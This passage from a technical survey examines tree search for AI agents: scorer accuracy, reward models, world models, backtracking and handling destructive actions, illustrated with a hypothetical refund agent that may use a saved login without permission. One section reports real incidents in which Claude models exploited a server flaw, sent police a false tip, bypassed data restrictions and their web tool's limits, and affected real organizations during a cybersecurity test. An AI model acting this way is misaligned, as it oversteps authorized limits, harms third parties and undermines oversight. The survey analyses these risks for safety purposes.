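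These results are from 2024, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the percentages are out of date. The point about noise probably still holds, but how much averaging helps depends on how much a model's judgements vary.

Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If GPT-4o always took a "request received" page to mean that the customer had been paid, asking it 20 times would give the same wrong score. Averaging takes a lot of compute too, because 20 judgements for each of up to 20 situations can mean 400 calls to the judge in a single search. *LatentSift* (2026) raises a similar concern about SWE-Search, a tree search for software agents that calls a model for an estimate at every node.

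Tang and colleagues score actions by comparison instead. Language models are inconsistent when they score one situation in isolation, and a small change in the prompt can shift the score. So the judge receives all the candidate actions from one situation, with the result of each, and scores them together. This should make it easier to tell similar actions apart. It may be less useful for comparing actions from different parts of the tree, which the judge never sees together.

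*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with experts, who reviewed 1,302 attempts by web agents. When a model judge called an attempt successful, the experts agreed at most 70% of the time. The experts also noted whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. Only about 7% of the warnings about such actions from GPT-4o mini, the one judge with detailed results here, were correct, so a judge like that would be a poor safeguard against the saved login.

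LLM judges have been more accurate on smartphone tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 attempts at such tasks. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The top result came from a simple method that gives the model up to 48 screenshots, and more elaborate methods rarely improved on it. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences.

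Wang and colleagues also examined the mistakes of two of the models. One tended to reject successful attempts, which in a tree search would mean it kept searching needlessly after the task was done. The other tended to accept failed attempts, which could end the search before the task was finished. Both sets of human comparisons cover finished attempts, but a tree search also has to score unfinished ones, which is probably harder.

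### Reward models trained for the job

Developers can train a model to do the scoring instead of prompting a general one. An outcome reward model rates a finished attempt, and a process reward model rates individual steps. A search that branches partway through a task needs step scores, because an outcome score comes too late to guide it and doesn't identify which step went wrong.

Training a process reward model requires examples of right and wrong steps, and useful wrong steps are hard to construct. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, examined an existing set of training pairs for web agents, each with a good action and a bad one. Both actions had the same type and referred to something on the page in only 24% of the pairs. In many of the others, the bad action was easy to spot, for example because it named a button that didn't exist. A model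 can learn to recognise invalid actions from such pairs without learning which of two sensible actions is better. An agent that already rejects invalid actions would gain little from such a model.

Peng and colleagues therefore built harder pairs from recordings of successful tasks. The wrong action might be clicking "search" before typing anything, or choosing the 1984 film of *Dune* instead of the 2021 one. This raised the share of well-matched pairs to 75%. When the resulting model guided a search on a set of web tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 14 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 13.

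These models don't always transfer to new kinds of tasks. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 steps from agents that use software tools, each with a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, while guessing would score about 50%. One of them, from *Web-Shepherd* (2025), was built to pick the best of five actions on a website. Three general models did much better without special training: Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 75%, GPT-5 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%.

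A small model that Li and colleagues trained had the highest average, 79%, but its lead comes from only one of the four sources of test steps. On that source it scored 86% and GPT-5 scored 44%, and the small model's training data included other steps from the same source. GPT-5 scored higher on the other three.

When the scorers chose among eight candidates on real tasks, those with less than 50% accuracy often made the agent do worse than it would have without them.

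### Tests and other program checks

A program check gives the same answer every time and usually takes little compute. Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search is most effective on tasks with this kind of reliable check, such as mathematics and programming. But a check's quality depends on the conditions someone wrote into it. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that unit tests, which check small parts of a program, can't distinguish between two corrections that pass the same number of tests, and that some tests are badly written.

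On websites, program checks tend to reject successful attempts, whereas model judges tend to accept failed ones. Lù and colleagues found that when a benchmark's rules counted an attempt as a success, the experts agreed 84% of the time, a higher rate than for any of the model judges. However, agents often reached the goal in a way that the rules didn't cover, so the rules recognised only 56% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, compared with 72% to 90% for the model judges. A search that relied on the rules would therefore often throw away a right result, although it would rarely stop at a wrong one.

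*R2E-Gym* (2025) trains one model to write tests that reproduce a software bug, and a second to score whole attempts without running any code. It also discards corrections that break existing functions. Combining the test results with the second model's scores picked better corrections than using either alone.

*SWE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict what a test report would contain without running the tests. Using this model to choose among eight attempts at each software problem raised the share of solved problems from 55% to 68%. Two earlier scorers, choosing from the same attempts, reached about 59% and 60%. These scorers chose among complete attempts rather than guiding a tree search, but the results show how much of the benefit of extra attempts a weak scorer can lose.

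Combining scores means giving each one a weight. Suppose the refund agent's score is a weighted average of the original score (0.3 for the form, 0.5 for the supervisor and 0.9 for the login) and a permission score, which is 1 for the form and the supervisor and 0 for the login. If permission has a weight of 30%, the supervisor scores highest, with 0.65 to the login's 0.63. At 25%, the login scores highest, with 0.675 to the supervisor's 0.625. A developer adjusting the weights to increase completed refunds could make the login score highest without noticing.

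### How accurate the scorer has to be

The easiest scorer to set up is the proposer itself, prompted to judge whether its own work is correct. Chen and colleagues tested this with CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023. They gave it pairs of programs sampled from its own output, one right and one wrong, and checked which it scored higher. It scored the right one higher 58% and 49% of the time on two sets of database questions, and 62% of the time on a set of school mathematics questions.

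Its accuracy improved once it had more information. Chen and colleagues ran each program, gave a score of 0 to any that crashed, and showed the model the output of the rest. Accuracy on the harder database questions rose from 49% to 80%. This may also explain why GPT-4o was useful as a judge of its own actions in the VisualWebArena experiment. It scored each page after the agent had reached it, so it had information that it lacked when it proposed the action.

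Chen and colleagues simulated scorers of different accuracy to find out how accurate a scorer must be before tree search is worthwhile. With probability *τ*, the simulated scorer returned a program's true score *s*, computed from the correct answer, and otherwise it returned 1 − *s*. They then compared tree search with two simpler methods, re-ranking and iterative correction. Re-ranking generates a few complete programs and picks the one with the highest score, while iterative correction repeatedly revises a program.

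With *τ* at 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than both alternatives. At 0.9, its results improved sharply and it did better than both. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long. None of the real scorers tested in full runs gave tree search a statistically significant advantage over re-ranking, even when they could use the programs' output. On the easier database questions, the best scorer reached 70.3% with re-ranking and 67.5% with tree search.

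Tree search needs a better scorer than re-ranking does because it acts on scores earlier and more often. Re-ranking uses the scorer once, on finished programs, while tree search uses it after every step, so a high score for a bad first line can send the whole search in the wrong direction. The number of candidates also matters, because picking the right action out of five means ranking it above four others. If its mistakes were independent, a scorer that is right in 75% of pairs would do this only 32% of the time, compared with 66% for one that is right in 90% of pairs. Real mistakes tend to be correlated, so the actual figures are probably higher, but the gap between the two scorers would still be large.

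The 90% figure is not a general law, because it comes from small 2023 models and from simulated mistakes that turned a perfect score into a zero, which is harsher than most real mistakes. The search also stopped as soon as its queue contained a complete program, so it had little chance to recover from an early error. Koh and colleagues got a different result on websites, where tree search solved 37% of tasks and choosing among complete attempts levelled off at around 30%, with GPT-4o as the judge for both. Lù and colleagues later found that only about 60% of the VisualWebArena attempts that GPT-4o judges called successful really were. The comparison is loose, because they used different prompts and didn't average 20 judgements as Koh and colleagues did, but it suggests that a search can benefit from a scorer well short of 90%.

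## How the agent tries actions out and returns to earlier states

To score the result of an action, the agent has to try the action somewhere. In the refund example, it used a test copy of the order system, but it could have used the live system or asked a language model to predict what would happen. The choice affects how long the search takes, how accurate the results are, and whether an action that the agent later rejects has already affected someone.

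### Live system, copy or prediction

Trying actions on the live system gives accurate results without anyone having to build a separate test environment, but the actions have real effects. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that one shopping site can offer many actions that are hard to reverse, such as placing an order, creating an account or changing privacy settings. These actions are destructive, meaning that backtracking can't undo their effects. The refund agent can safely look up an order on the live system, but it can't safely approve a refund just to see what happens.

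Destructive actions have no lasting effect in a copy that the agent can restore, provided the copy can't send messages or payments out. Koh and colleagues ran their search on copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, where the agent executed every candidate action. Copies take work to build and maintain, and their results are reliable only as far as the copies match the real system. A copy of the order system can show whether the form goes through, but it doesn't contain a supervisor. A developer would have to write a stand-in, and the score for asking the supervisor would then depend on how often the stand-in approves.

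The agent can also search without executing actions, by using a world model to predict their results. Reasoning via Planning, one of the 2023 methods, works entirely this way. Gu and colleagues applied the idea to websites in an agent called WebDreamer. GPT-4o describes how each candidate action would change the page, then scores these predictions much as Koh and colleagues' judge scores real pages. The agent executes the highest-scoring action on the real website and searches again from the new page.

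Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a single-pass agent and with Koh and colleagues' tree search agent on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. All three agents used GPT-4o. The ranges below cover the averages for three websites.

| Agent | Where it tries actions | Actions per task | Seconds per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-pass | Nowhere | 3.4–5.1 | 68–88 | 17.6% |
| Tree search | Restorable copy | 9.9–13.6 | 749–972 | 26.2% |
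| WebDreamer | Prediction | 4.1–5.2 | 179–234 | 23.6% |

WebDreamer solved six fewer tasks than tree search, a difference that could be due to chance, and took about a quarter of the time. It also worked on real websites, where Gu and colleagues considered tree search infeasible because nobody can reset the sites. It solved 37 of 100 tasks in one set, compared with 26 for the single-pass agent, and 26 of 104 in another, compared with 21.

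The predictions seem to help. When Gu and colleagues removed them and had GPT-4o rate the candidate actions directly, most of the gain on shopping tasks disappeared. WebDreamer did best when it predicted only one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. At those depths, the model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every branch looked likely to succeed.

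For the refund, a world model could probably predict that the form will join a queue and that using the login will get the money paid. It has much less information for predicting what this supervisor will say, or whether using the login will set off a security alert. Rejected actions cause no harm because the agent never executes them, but the chosen action still runs on the live system. If the prediction was wrong, the agent finds out afterwards.

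Training a world model can also involve live websites. Gu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million recorded interactions. A program collected these by visiting public web pages and semi-randomly clicking, typing and choosing menu options. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful data, but only after the program had taken the actions that produced it.

### Returning to an earlier state

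An agent that predicts the results of its actions instead of executing them can return to an earlier state by going back to an earlier piece of text, but one that executes them has to restore the environment.

Koh and colleagues' search returns to earlier states by reset and replay. It stores the sequence of actions that led to each state, then resets the website to its starting state and repeats the sequence. The browser's back button would be quicker, but it can lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page.

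Replay gets slower as the tree gets deeper. To try five actions from a page ten clicks from the start, the agent has to return to that page four times, which takes 40 clicks. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, tree search took about ten times as long as the single-pass agent, which they attribute to the extra actions and the backtracking.

Replay also assumes that the same actions always lead to the same situation. That is reasonable for a website that researchers host themselves and nobody else is using. On a live website, prices change, items sell out and other people post. Suppose the refund agent reached its order by opening a list and clicking the third row. If a colleague closes another order in the meantime, the third row may belong to a different customer. The replay still runs without an error, and the agent's next action could refund the wrong person. Even if that action does no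 harm, the search will assign its score to the earlier situation, although the agent was in a different one.

With a snapshot, the agent can return to an earlier state without replaying the actions that led to it. For a coding agent, the scaffold can save a version of the project's files before each action and restore it afterwards. A snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) can save the whole disk and the memory of running programs. Snapshots take storage and some time, but they work even if repeating the actions would give different results.

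Koh and colleagues give programming and Microsoft Excel as settings where an agent can always undo or reset its actions. That is true of changes to files, but restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse effects outside it, such as those of a coding agent publishing a software package or sending an email. Restoring a snapshot of the order system could likewise return the order to "unpaid" after the bank has already sent the money.

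### How WebOperator handles destructive actions

Dihan and colleagues designed WebOperator for websites that the agent can't reset. They list five earlier tree-search methods for web agents, including those by Koh and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, and classify all five as unable to handle destructive actions.

WebOperator divides the state of a website into two parts. Temporary state includes the contents of the open page, the scroll position and the open tabs. Persistent state includes data on the server, cookies and anything the site has stored in the browser. WebOperator calls an action safe if it changes only temporary state, and destructive if it changes persistent state. This definition of destructive is broad enough to cover both making a payment and saving a draft that the agent could easily delete.

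Unlike Koh and colleagues' agent, WebOperator scores candidate actions before executing them. A model judges how much each action would help complete a checklist of steps for the task. WebOperator then puts the actions in a queue and executes only the one it selects. This alone keeps many rejected actions from running.

Before executing an action, WebOperator uses simple rules to predict whether it is destructive. Clicking a link counts as safe, but clicking a button counts as potentially destructive unless its label suggests something harmless, such as "back", "search" or "refresh". Pressing Enter in a text field also counts as potentially destructive, because it often submits a form. In the published pseudocode, however, every action counts as safe if the user isn't logged in.

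The agent normally works through the safe actions in its queue before executing a destructive one. A destructive action can go ahead of them if the queue is over its limit or contains more than one destructive action. When the agent trims an overfull queue, it keeps only the destructive action with the highest score, since executing one makes the others irrelevant.

These rules depend on whether an action is reversible, not on whether the agent has permission to take it. Filing the refund form, messaging the supervisor and approving the refund with the saved login all involve pressing a button that changes data on a server, so all three count as destructive. With the original scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, trimming the queue would remove the form and the message and keep the approval.

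After executing an action, WebOperator checks the requests that the browser sent. Web browsers use GET requests to fetch data, and usually use POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests to change it. If the agent finds one of these four, it treats the action as destructive. Only about 37% of the actions flagged before execution turned out to be destructive by this test, so the first set of rules raises many false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions those rules miss.

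The network check detects a harmful action only after the browser has sent the request. If the refund agent presses "Approve", the company may already have paid by the time the check finds the request. WebOperator then marks every earlier situation as invalid, empties the queue and makes the current situation the new root of the tree. This keeps the search tree accurate, because the agent no longer tries to return to a situation in which the refund was unpaid, but it doesn't recover any money the company has paid.

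WebOperator uses checkpoints to save time when backtracking among safe actions. A checkpoint is a page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. To return to an earlier page, the agent goes straight to the nearest checkpoint before it and replays only the steps after that checkpoint. If a page is ten clicks from the start and there is a checkpoint two clicks before it, returning to the page four times would take four page loads and eight clicks instead of 40 clicks.

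The agent also tests each return in a parallel browser tab. It compares the page there with the one it stored on its first visit, focusing on the element it used next. It checks that the element still exists, that its label and other properties match, and that the surrounding part of the page hasn't changed. If something differs, the agent closes the new tab and picks another action from the queue. If everything matches, the new tab replaces the old one. In the refund example, this check could detect that the third row now belongs to another customer.

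Dihan and colleagues seem to overstate how reliably the rehearsal works as a backup when the rules miss a destructive action. Two tabs in the same browser normally share a login and connect to the same server, so closing one doesn't undo a message sent from it. If the rules wrongly counted "Send" as safe, a rehearsal that included that step could send the message again. In the written description, the agent compares the pages before each replayed action, but in the pseudocode it compares them afterward. If the software follows the pseudocode, the agent could click on the wrong customer's order before reaching the check that should prevent it.

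Plain tree search solved 80 of Dihan and colleagues' 155 web tasks, and adding the checkpoints and the rules for destructive actions did not change that number. The rehearsal, which was added later, raised the number solved from 91 to 93. These figures count completed tasks, so they give little indication of how much harm the precautions would prevent.

WebOperator shows that an agent can run a tree search on live websites without resetting them. It solved 82 of 129 tasks on real sites, compared with 63 for AgentOccam, another agent. Many of the tasks involved looking things up on sites such as ArXiv and Wolfram Alpha, where an agent can do little damage. Dihan and colleagues warn that the rehearsal may always fail on sites that change constantly. The agent then couldn't backtrack at all, and the search would become a single path.

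### What rejected branches leave behind

An agent that explores a live system can do harm on a branch it later rejects. Suppose the refund agent uses reset and replay, and its scorer gives permission a weight of 30%. As calculated earlier, asking the supervisor then scores 0.65 and using the login scores 0.63. The agent tries all three options, including using the login, and then tries three ways to follow up its message to the supervisor: attaching the receipt, sending a reminder and writing to a second supervisor. Attaching the receipt scores highest, so the agent starts over and carries out that path.

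| Stage | Actions in order | Actions executed |
|---|---|---:|
| Trying the three options | Form; message; login | 3 |
| Trying the three follow-ups | Message, receipt; message, reminder; message, second supervisor | 6 |
| Carrying out the chosen path | Message, receipt | 2 |

The agent executes 11 actions and keeps two. In a copy of the system, each reset would undo the earlier actions, but on the live system the agent can only reopen the start page, which leaves their effects in place. As a result, the first supervisor has received the same message five times and a reminder, the second supervisor has received a message, the form is in the queue, and the customer already has the money.

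The final path contains one message and one receipt. Someone who reviewed only that path would conclude that the agent had asked for permission and had not used the login, so testers also need a record of the rejected branches.

In this example, the scorer correctly rated the supervisor above the login, but only after the agent had used the login. Koh and colleagues suggest building safety constraints into the scorer to prevent dangerous actions. In their algorithm, however, the agent reaches a situation before the scorer rates it. A low score can stop the agent from continuing down that branch, but it can't prevent the action that led there. They also suggest using a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, or fixed rules that put certain pages off limits. Either would work before the agent acts.

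The gap between actions executed and actions kept can be much larger with Koh and colleagues' settings. Their search stops when it scores its 20th situation, so it can expand up to 19 situations and execute five actions from each, for a total of 95 actions, not counting replays. The final path has at most five. Gu and colleagues measured far lower averages of 10 to 14 actions per task, probably in part because many searches end early.

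Repeated attempts have a similar problem. If an agent makes five full attempts at buying something and then picks the best, it may have placed five orders. Koh and colleagues consider repeated attempts harder to control than tree search, because the agent has to finish each one before the scorer can rate it.

### Testing on live websites

Tests of AI agents have already affected real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on October 9, 2026, describes actions its Claude models took during testing and everyday use inside the company. The report documents what can happen when an agent under test has access to live systems, though it does not concern tree search.

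Anthropic describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

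In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, which the model used to submit an invented sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

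WebOperator's published rules probably wouldn't have stopped this submission. The instructions prohibited logging in, so the agent was presumably logged out, and the pseudocode classifies every action as safe in that case. The network check would probably have detected the submission, but only after the browser had sent the tip.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Tree search could make this more common, because the software automatically tries another branch when one fails, but these incidents provide no evidence either way.

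A simulated environment doesn't contain the harm from an agent's actions if it is connected to the outside. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests.

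Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Until then, its evaluators will have to rely more on copies and simulations, which can miss problems that depend on details nobody thought to include. With a copied website, evaluators would have found the false tip only if the copy had a working tip form and someone checked what the agent sent.

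## What search adds to performance, and what it costs

Published gains from tree search range from a few percentage points to a more than twofold increase in the number of tasks solved. Most of these results compare a searching agent with the same agent making one attempt, which uses far less computation. When the baseline can use a similar amount of computation for independent attempts or longer reasoning, the advantage of search usually shrinks.

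### Gains over simpler agents

In 2024, Koh and colleagues reported the first clear gains from tree search on realistic websites. The table shows their main results with GPT-4o, along with later results for software and desktop tasks.

| Search agent | Model | Tasks | Baseline | With tree search | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Koh and colleagues | GPT-4o | 910 in VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% | 20 situations |
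| Koh and colleagues | GPT-4o | 812 in WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% | 20 situations |
| SWE-Search | GPT-4o | 300 in SWE-bench Lite | 25.7% | 31.0% | 100 rounds |
| SWE-Search | Qwen2.5-72B | 300 in SWE-bench Lite | 18.0% | 24.7% | 100 rounds |
| Agent Alpha | GPT-5-mini | OSWorld | 54.3% | 64.3% | 20 rounds |

In the two website rows, both agents could take at most five actions per task, not counting the ones the search tried and rejected. Allowing the single-pass agent 30 actions on VisualWebArena raised its success rate only to 19.8%, so more actions would not have closed the gap. The weaker Llama-3-70B gained more from search, with its success rate rising from 7.6% to 16.7%. But GPT-4o did the scoring in these experiments, so part of that gain probably came from the stronger model's judgement.

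Koh and colleagues varied the size of the search on the same 200 tasks they used to compare scorers. A budget of five situations raised the success rate from 24.5% to 32.0%, and the full budget of 20 raised it to 37.0%. Looking only one step ahead also gave 32.0% with five candidates, but 26.0% with three. So more than half of the gain came from comparing options for the next action, and the rest came from looking further ahead.

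Other changes to an agent can improve performance much more than tree search does. AgentOccam, which changes how web pages appear to the model, solved 43.1% of the WebArena tasks without tree search, more than twice the share that Koh and colleagues' agent solved with it. The two methods could in principle be combined.

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) applied Monte Carlo tree search to bugs from real software projects. The agent can edit code, run existing tests and write new ones, but it cannot see the tests that decide whether the bug is fixed. A model scores each situation and explains the score, and the proposer reads the explanation if the search returns to that point. The search produces up to five candidate fixes, and several copies of a model debate which one to pick. When at least one candidate was right, the debate chose a right one 84% of the time, compared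 with 73% when candidates were picked by average score.

Antoniades and colleagues tested five models, and all of them improved using search. They reported an average relative gain of 23%, but they divided each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the baseline score, as is usual, gives about 30%. The baseline was a single run of the same agent, while the search could take up to 100 rounds, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the tree from the benefit of extra computation.

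Tang and colleagues compare their desktop agent, Agent Alpha, with a more demanding baseline, Agent S3, which makes several complete attempts at a task and picks the best. In the headline result, Agent Alpha scored 77.3% on OSWorld with GPT-5.2, and Agent S3 scored 72.6% with ten attempts. But Agent S3 used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so the difference could come from the models. The comparison in the table is better controlled, because both agents used GPT-5-mini, with Agent S3 choosing among three attempts. Even there, Agent Alpha took an average of 1,117 seconds on the tasks it solved, compared with 313 for Agent S3. Tang and colleagues describe the computational budgets as comparable, but with 3.6 times as long, Agent S3 could probably have made more than three attempts.

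### Search over whole programs

Machine-learning research suits tree search unusually well because each node can be a complete program that trains a model, and the model's accuracy on held-out data provides a score. The standard test is MLE-bench, which *Praxist* (2026) describes as 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its result would have beaten a set threshold on the human leaderboard.

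The original reference agent, AIDE, uses tree search. With OpenAI's o1-preview, it won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026). By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) had reached 76.0% in a single run with 48 hours per competition. The models, hardware and time allowed all changed between the two results, so the difference doesn't measure progress in search.

The performance of Meta's AIRA agent, which uses Monte Carlo tree search with the UCT rule, depends heavily on the underlying model. When *MARS* (2026) re-ran AIRA under controlled conditions, the agent won medals in 20.0% of the test competitions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, using the same search method. AIRA's successor, described in *AIRA_2* (2026), had an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours on a set of 30 competitions, compared with 72.7% for the best rival. Another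 48 hours added only 1.6 points.

Among the leading systems, those that search a tree or graph of solutions have no obvious advantage over the others. MLEvolve, which lets branches borrow from each other, won medals in 65.3% of the competitions in 12 hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Iris, which builds its work around open questions instead of candidate solutions, reached 64.9% in the same time with Claude Opus 4.6. *ScienceFlow* reached 70.2% in 24 hours with a DeepSeek model.

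Differences between agents that use the same model can be very small. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) introduces Arbor, an agent that keeps a tree of hypotheses. With Gemini 3 Flash, Arbor won medals in 18 of the 22 easier competitions, the same number as the best other agent using that model. Switching Arbor to GPT-5.5 added one more medal.

The strongest reason to doubt that a tree is necessary here comes from *FML-bench* (2026), which directly compares the search strategies of six research agents. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, keeps a code change only if it improves the score, and never goes back to explore a second branch. Overall, it did as well as The AI Scientist v2, which uses best-first tree search, and both did much better than the other four. If most good changes build on the current best program, saving the alternatives may not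 help much. Trying many programs against one validation score also risks overfitting to that score, with or without a tree.

### Giving independent attempts the same computation

*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) gives the usual argument for search over independent attempts: if scores for unfinished work are informative, a search can focus its computation on promising beginnings. In Koh and colleagues' comparison on the 200 website tasks, choosing among complete attempts reached its limit of 30% at about seven attempts. Search with a budget of five situations solved 32.0%, and they estimate that this takes about as much computation as five attempts, so the gap at equal computation was probably only a handful of tasks. More importantly, search kept improving with a larger budget, while extra attempts had stopped helping.

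*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with larger budgets. The study ran GPT-4o on 234 tasks from a classified-ads website, of which a single-pass agent solved 28.6%. Tree search's success rate rose from 35.0% to 47.5% as the search grew from two to 15 nodes per tree. Independent attempts with selection rose from 32.5% to 38.9% over a similar range of token use, up to roughly 12 times that of a single attempt.

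Some of that nine-point gap may come from parts of the agent other than the tree. The search agent also stored lessons from earlier tasks, retrieved the relevant ones for each new task, and scored situations through a debate between models. On all 910 VisualWebArena tasks, the full agent solved 33.7%. It solved 30.2% without the stored lessons, and 21.9% without either the lessons or search. So the search and its scorer account for about eight of the 12 points gained.

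The choice of tree search method has a less consistent effect. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, Yu and colleagues' plain Monte Carlo tree search solved 29.4% of tasks using 8.9 times the tokens of a single attempt, while Koh and colleagues' simpler best-first search solved 30.3% using 5.1 times the tokens. On the other two VisualWebArena websites, Monte Carlo tree search solved more tasks than best-first search but again used more tokens.

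In all these comparisons, a model chooses among the finished attempts. When a program can check the answer, independent attempts become more competitive, because only one has to succeed. Safety testers also have to decide how to divide a fixed budget, and the UK AI Security Institute has compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones.

### Reasoning models and DeepSeek's failed search

A reasoning model can do some of the same work inside a single attempt. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search early in developing its R1 reasoning model, then abandoned it for two reasons summarized in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

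The first was the number of possible branches. DeepSeek searched over tokens, and a language model can usually choose from tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so the tree grows far faster than in chess. DeepSeek kept the tree manageable by limiting how many times the search could extend each node, but this limit could exclude a branch that led to a better answer and leave the model stuck with the best one reachable from a few early choices.

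The second was the scorer, because DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge partial answers precisely. Without one, it couldn't reproduce the cycle behind AlphaZero, in which search finds better moves, training on those moves improves the network, and the improved network makes the next search better.

This evidence concerns using search to train a model, with very small steps. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that chooses among five web pages it has already visited. Such an agent has far fewer branches to consider, and the scorer can examine the real result of each action. But partial work is hard to score for agents too, as the earlier experiments with weak scorers showed.

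DeepSeek got better results by rewarding only the finished answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an initial version, R1-Zero, that generated 16 answers to each training question. A program rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format, and training made the model more likely to produce similar text. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to find ways to score well on them without solving the problem.

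During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer and included more checking and alternative approaches, though nobody had shown it how to search. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per question. Voting over several answers raised that to 86.7%, so independent attempts still improved accuracy after the model had learned to reason at length.

In one published example, the model has to solve an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Later it writes "Wait, wait", returns to the original equation and starts over. That resembles backtracking, but the abandoned algebra stays in the text and can influence everything the model writes after it.

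Longer reasoning also takes more compute every time the model is used. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from longer reasoning from the gains from training. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet model presumed to be its starting point. He estimated how much better the reasoning model would do if it used the same number of tokens as the earlier model, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

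| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points |

On the MATH questions, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the starting model. The estimates rest on one pair of models and an assumption about how they are related, but they suggest that a fair test of tree search should count reasoning tokens for both the search and the single attempt it is compared with, because a reasoning model can use many tokens in one attempt.

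Few experiments directly compare explicit search with a reasoning model. In one by Yu and colleagues, which used the text of the classified-ads website, GPT-4o with tree search solved 32.1% of tasks, while OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini solved 23.9% in a single pass. But o1-mini was a small model from 2024, so its performance is weak evidence about today's reasoning models.

They also trained GPT-4o on records of its own searches, including the wrong turns. The trained model could visit a page, judge it unhelpful and go back, without any search software. It solved 27.8% of tasks and used 3.6 times as many tokens as a short single-pass attempt, while the tree search used 9.6 times as many. The 27.8% figure overstates its performance on new tasks, because it includes tasks from the training data. The model solved 80% of those and 18.6% of the rest.

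### TreeFlex: the model chooses where to resume

TreeFlex (Li et al., Meta, October 2026) has the model choose which saved state to resume, without a selection formula or node scores.

The same model alternates between two roles:

- In Execution, it works on one branch with its usual tools. It stops when it saves a checkpoint with a short summary, or when it proposes a final answer.
- In Reflection, it reads the task and the summaries from every branch. It then picks a saved state and writes an instruction for what to do there, or approves a proposed answer and ends the search.

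When Execution resumes, the software restores only the path to the chosen state. For coding tasks, it also restores a snapshot of the project's files. The detailed work from other branches takes up no space in the model's context, the text it can read at one time. In the main experiments, each context could hold about 32,000 tokens beyond the initial prompt, and the model could choose a state up to ten times per task.

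The refund agent might file the form and save a summary reading "form in queue, several days' wait". After reflection, the search could return to the start with the instruction "ask a supervisor" or "find a faster way to issue the refund". The second instruction makes the agent more likely to use the saved login, even though the instruction doesn't mention the login. A tester could read that instruction, whereas the PUCT rule leaves only numbers to inspect.

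Li and colleagues train both roles together. For each task, the model carries out eight complete searches, and each gets a score *R* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal for a piece of text the model wrote is

$$\hat{A}=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(R+Q,0,1)-\bar{R}}{s},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. *Q* is a penalty for particular mistakes, such as −1 for an invalid tool call, and is otherwise 0. The clip function keeps *R* + *Q* between 0 and 1. If two of the eight searches succeed, $\bar{R}$ is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43. Text from the successful searches then gets a signal of 1.73, which makes similar text more likely in future, and text from the failures gets −0.58. There is no separate reward for branching or for choosing a particular node.

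#### Deep research

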